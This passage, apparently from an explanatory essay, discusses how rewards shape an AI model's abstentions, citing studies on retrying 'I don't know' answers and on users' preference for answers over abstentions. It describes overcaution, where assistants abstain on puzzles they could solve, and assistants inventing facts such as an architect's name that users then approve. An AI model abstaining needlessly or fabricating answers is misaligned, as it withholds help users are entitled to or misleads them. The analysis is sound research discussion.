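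Mohamadi and colleagues suggest, for future work, penalising unnecessary abstentions in some cases. Doing so would require knowing that the model could have answered. They have evidence that many abstentions are avoidable. When the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 output "I don't know", they had it try again, up to 64 attempts in total. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent, and the share left unanswered fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent. About four fifths of the puzzles that went from abstention to an answer were answered correctly.

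A user who regenerates "I don't know" may therefore have a good reason. A company that threw out every negative reaction to an abstention as unfair would lose evidence that its assistant gives up too easily. It would do better to keep the reactions and check a sample of the regenerated answers. If the question was a puzzle, those answers may well be right, but if it was about an obscure bandstand, they could all be invented.

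### Overriding what users prefer

If a reward makes an assistant abstain more often than users' reactions alone would, it needs a justification. The easiest case to justify is a mistake that the user missed. Someone who asks for an architect's name wants the real one, and would presumably withdraw their approval if they learned that the assistant had made it up. Lowering that answer's score is consistent with what the user wanted, even though the log shows that they approved.

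Making the assistant abstain is harder to justify when users doubt an answer but still prefer it to none. Nahar and colleagues concluded that this preference explains some of users' satisfaction with false answers. Such users may want somewhere to start, or may be happy to check the answer themselves. A company that makes the assistant abstain is replacing their judgment of how serious a mistake would be with its own, even though they would bear the consequences. The company could argue that mistakes also affect others, since a false name on a plaque misleads everyone who reads it, but this argument is much weaker for a private brainstorming session.

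One compromise is to let users choose how cautious the assistant should be. Mohamadi and colleagues tried something similar by training a single model on varying penalties and stating the penalty in each prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points for models trained separately for each penalty. For now, a company that wanted to offer a real choice would probably have to run several models.

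A hedged guess is another way to respect the preference for an answer. An assistant can say that it has found no record of the architect, then offer a name and say that the name is probably wrong. The user gets an answer and isn't misled about how reliable it is. But the hedge has to reflect the assistant's actual chance of being right, and a reward based on user reactions doesn't encourage this. Even if the company let the user choose between a guess and an abstention, it would still need checked answers to train the hedges.
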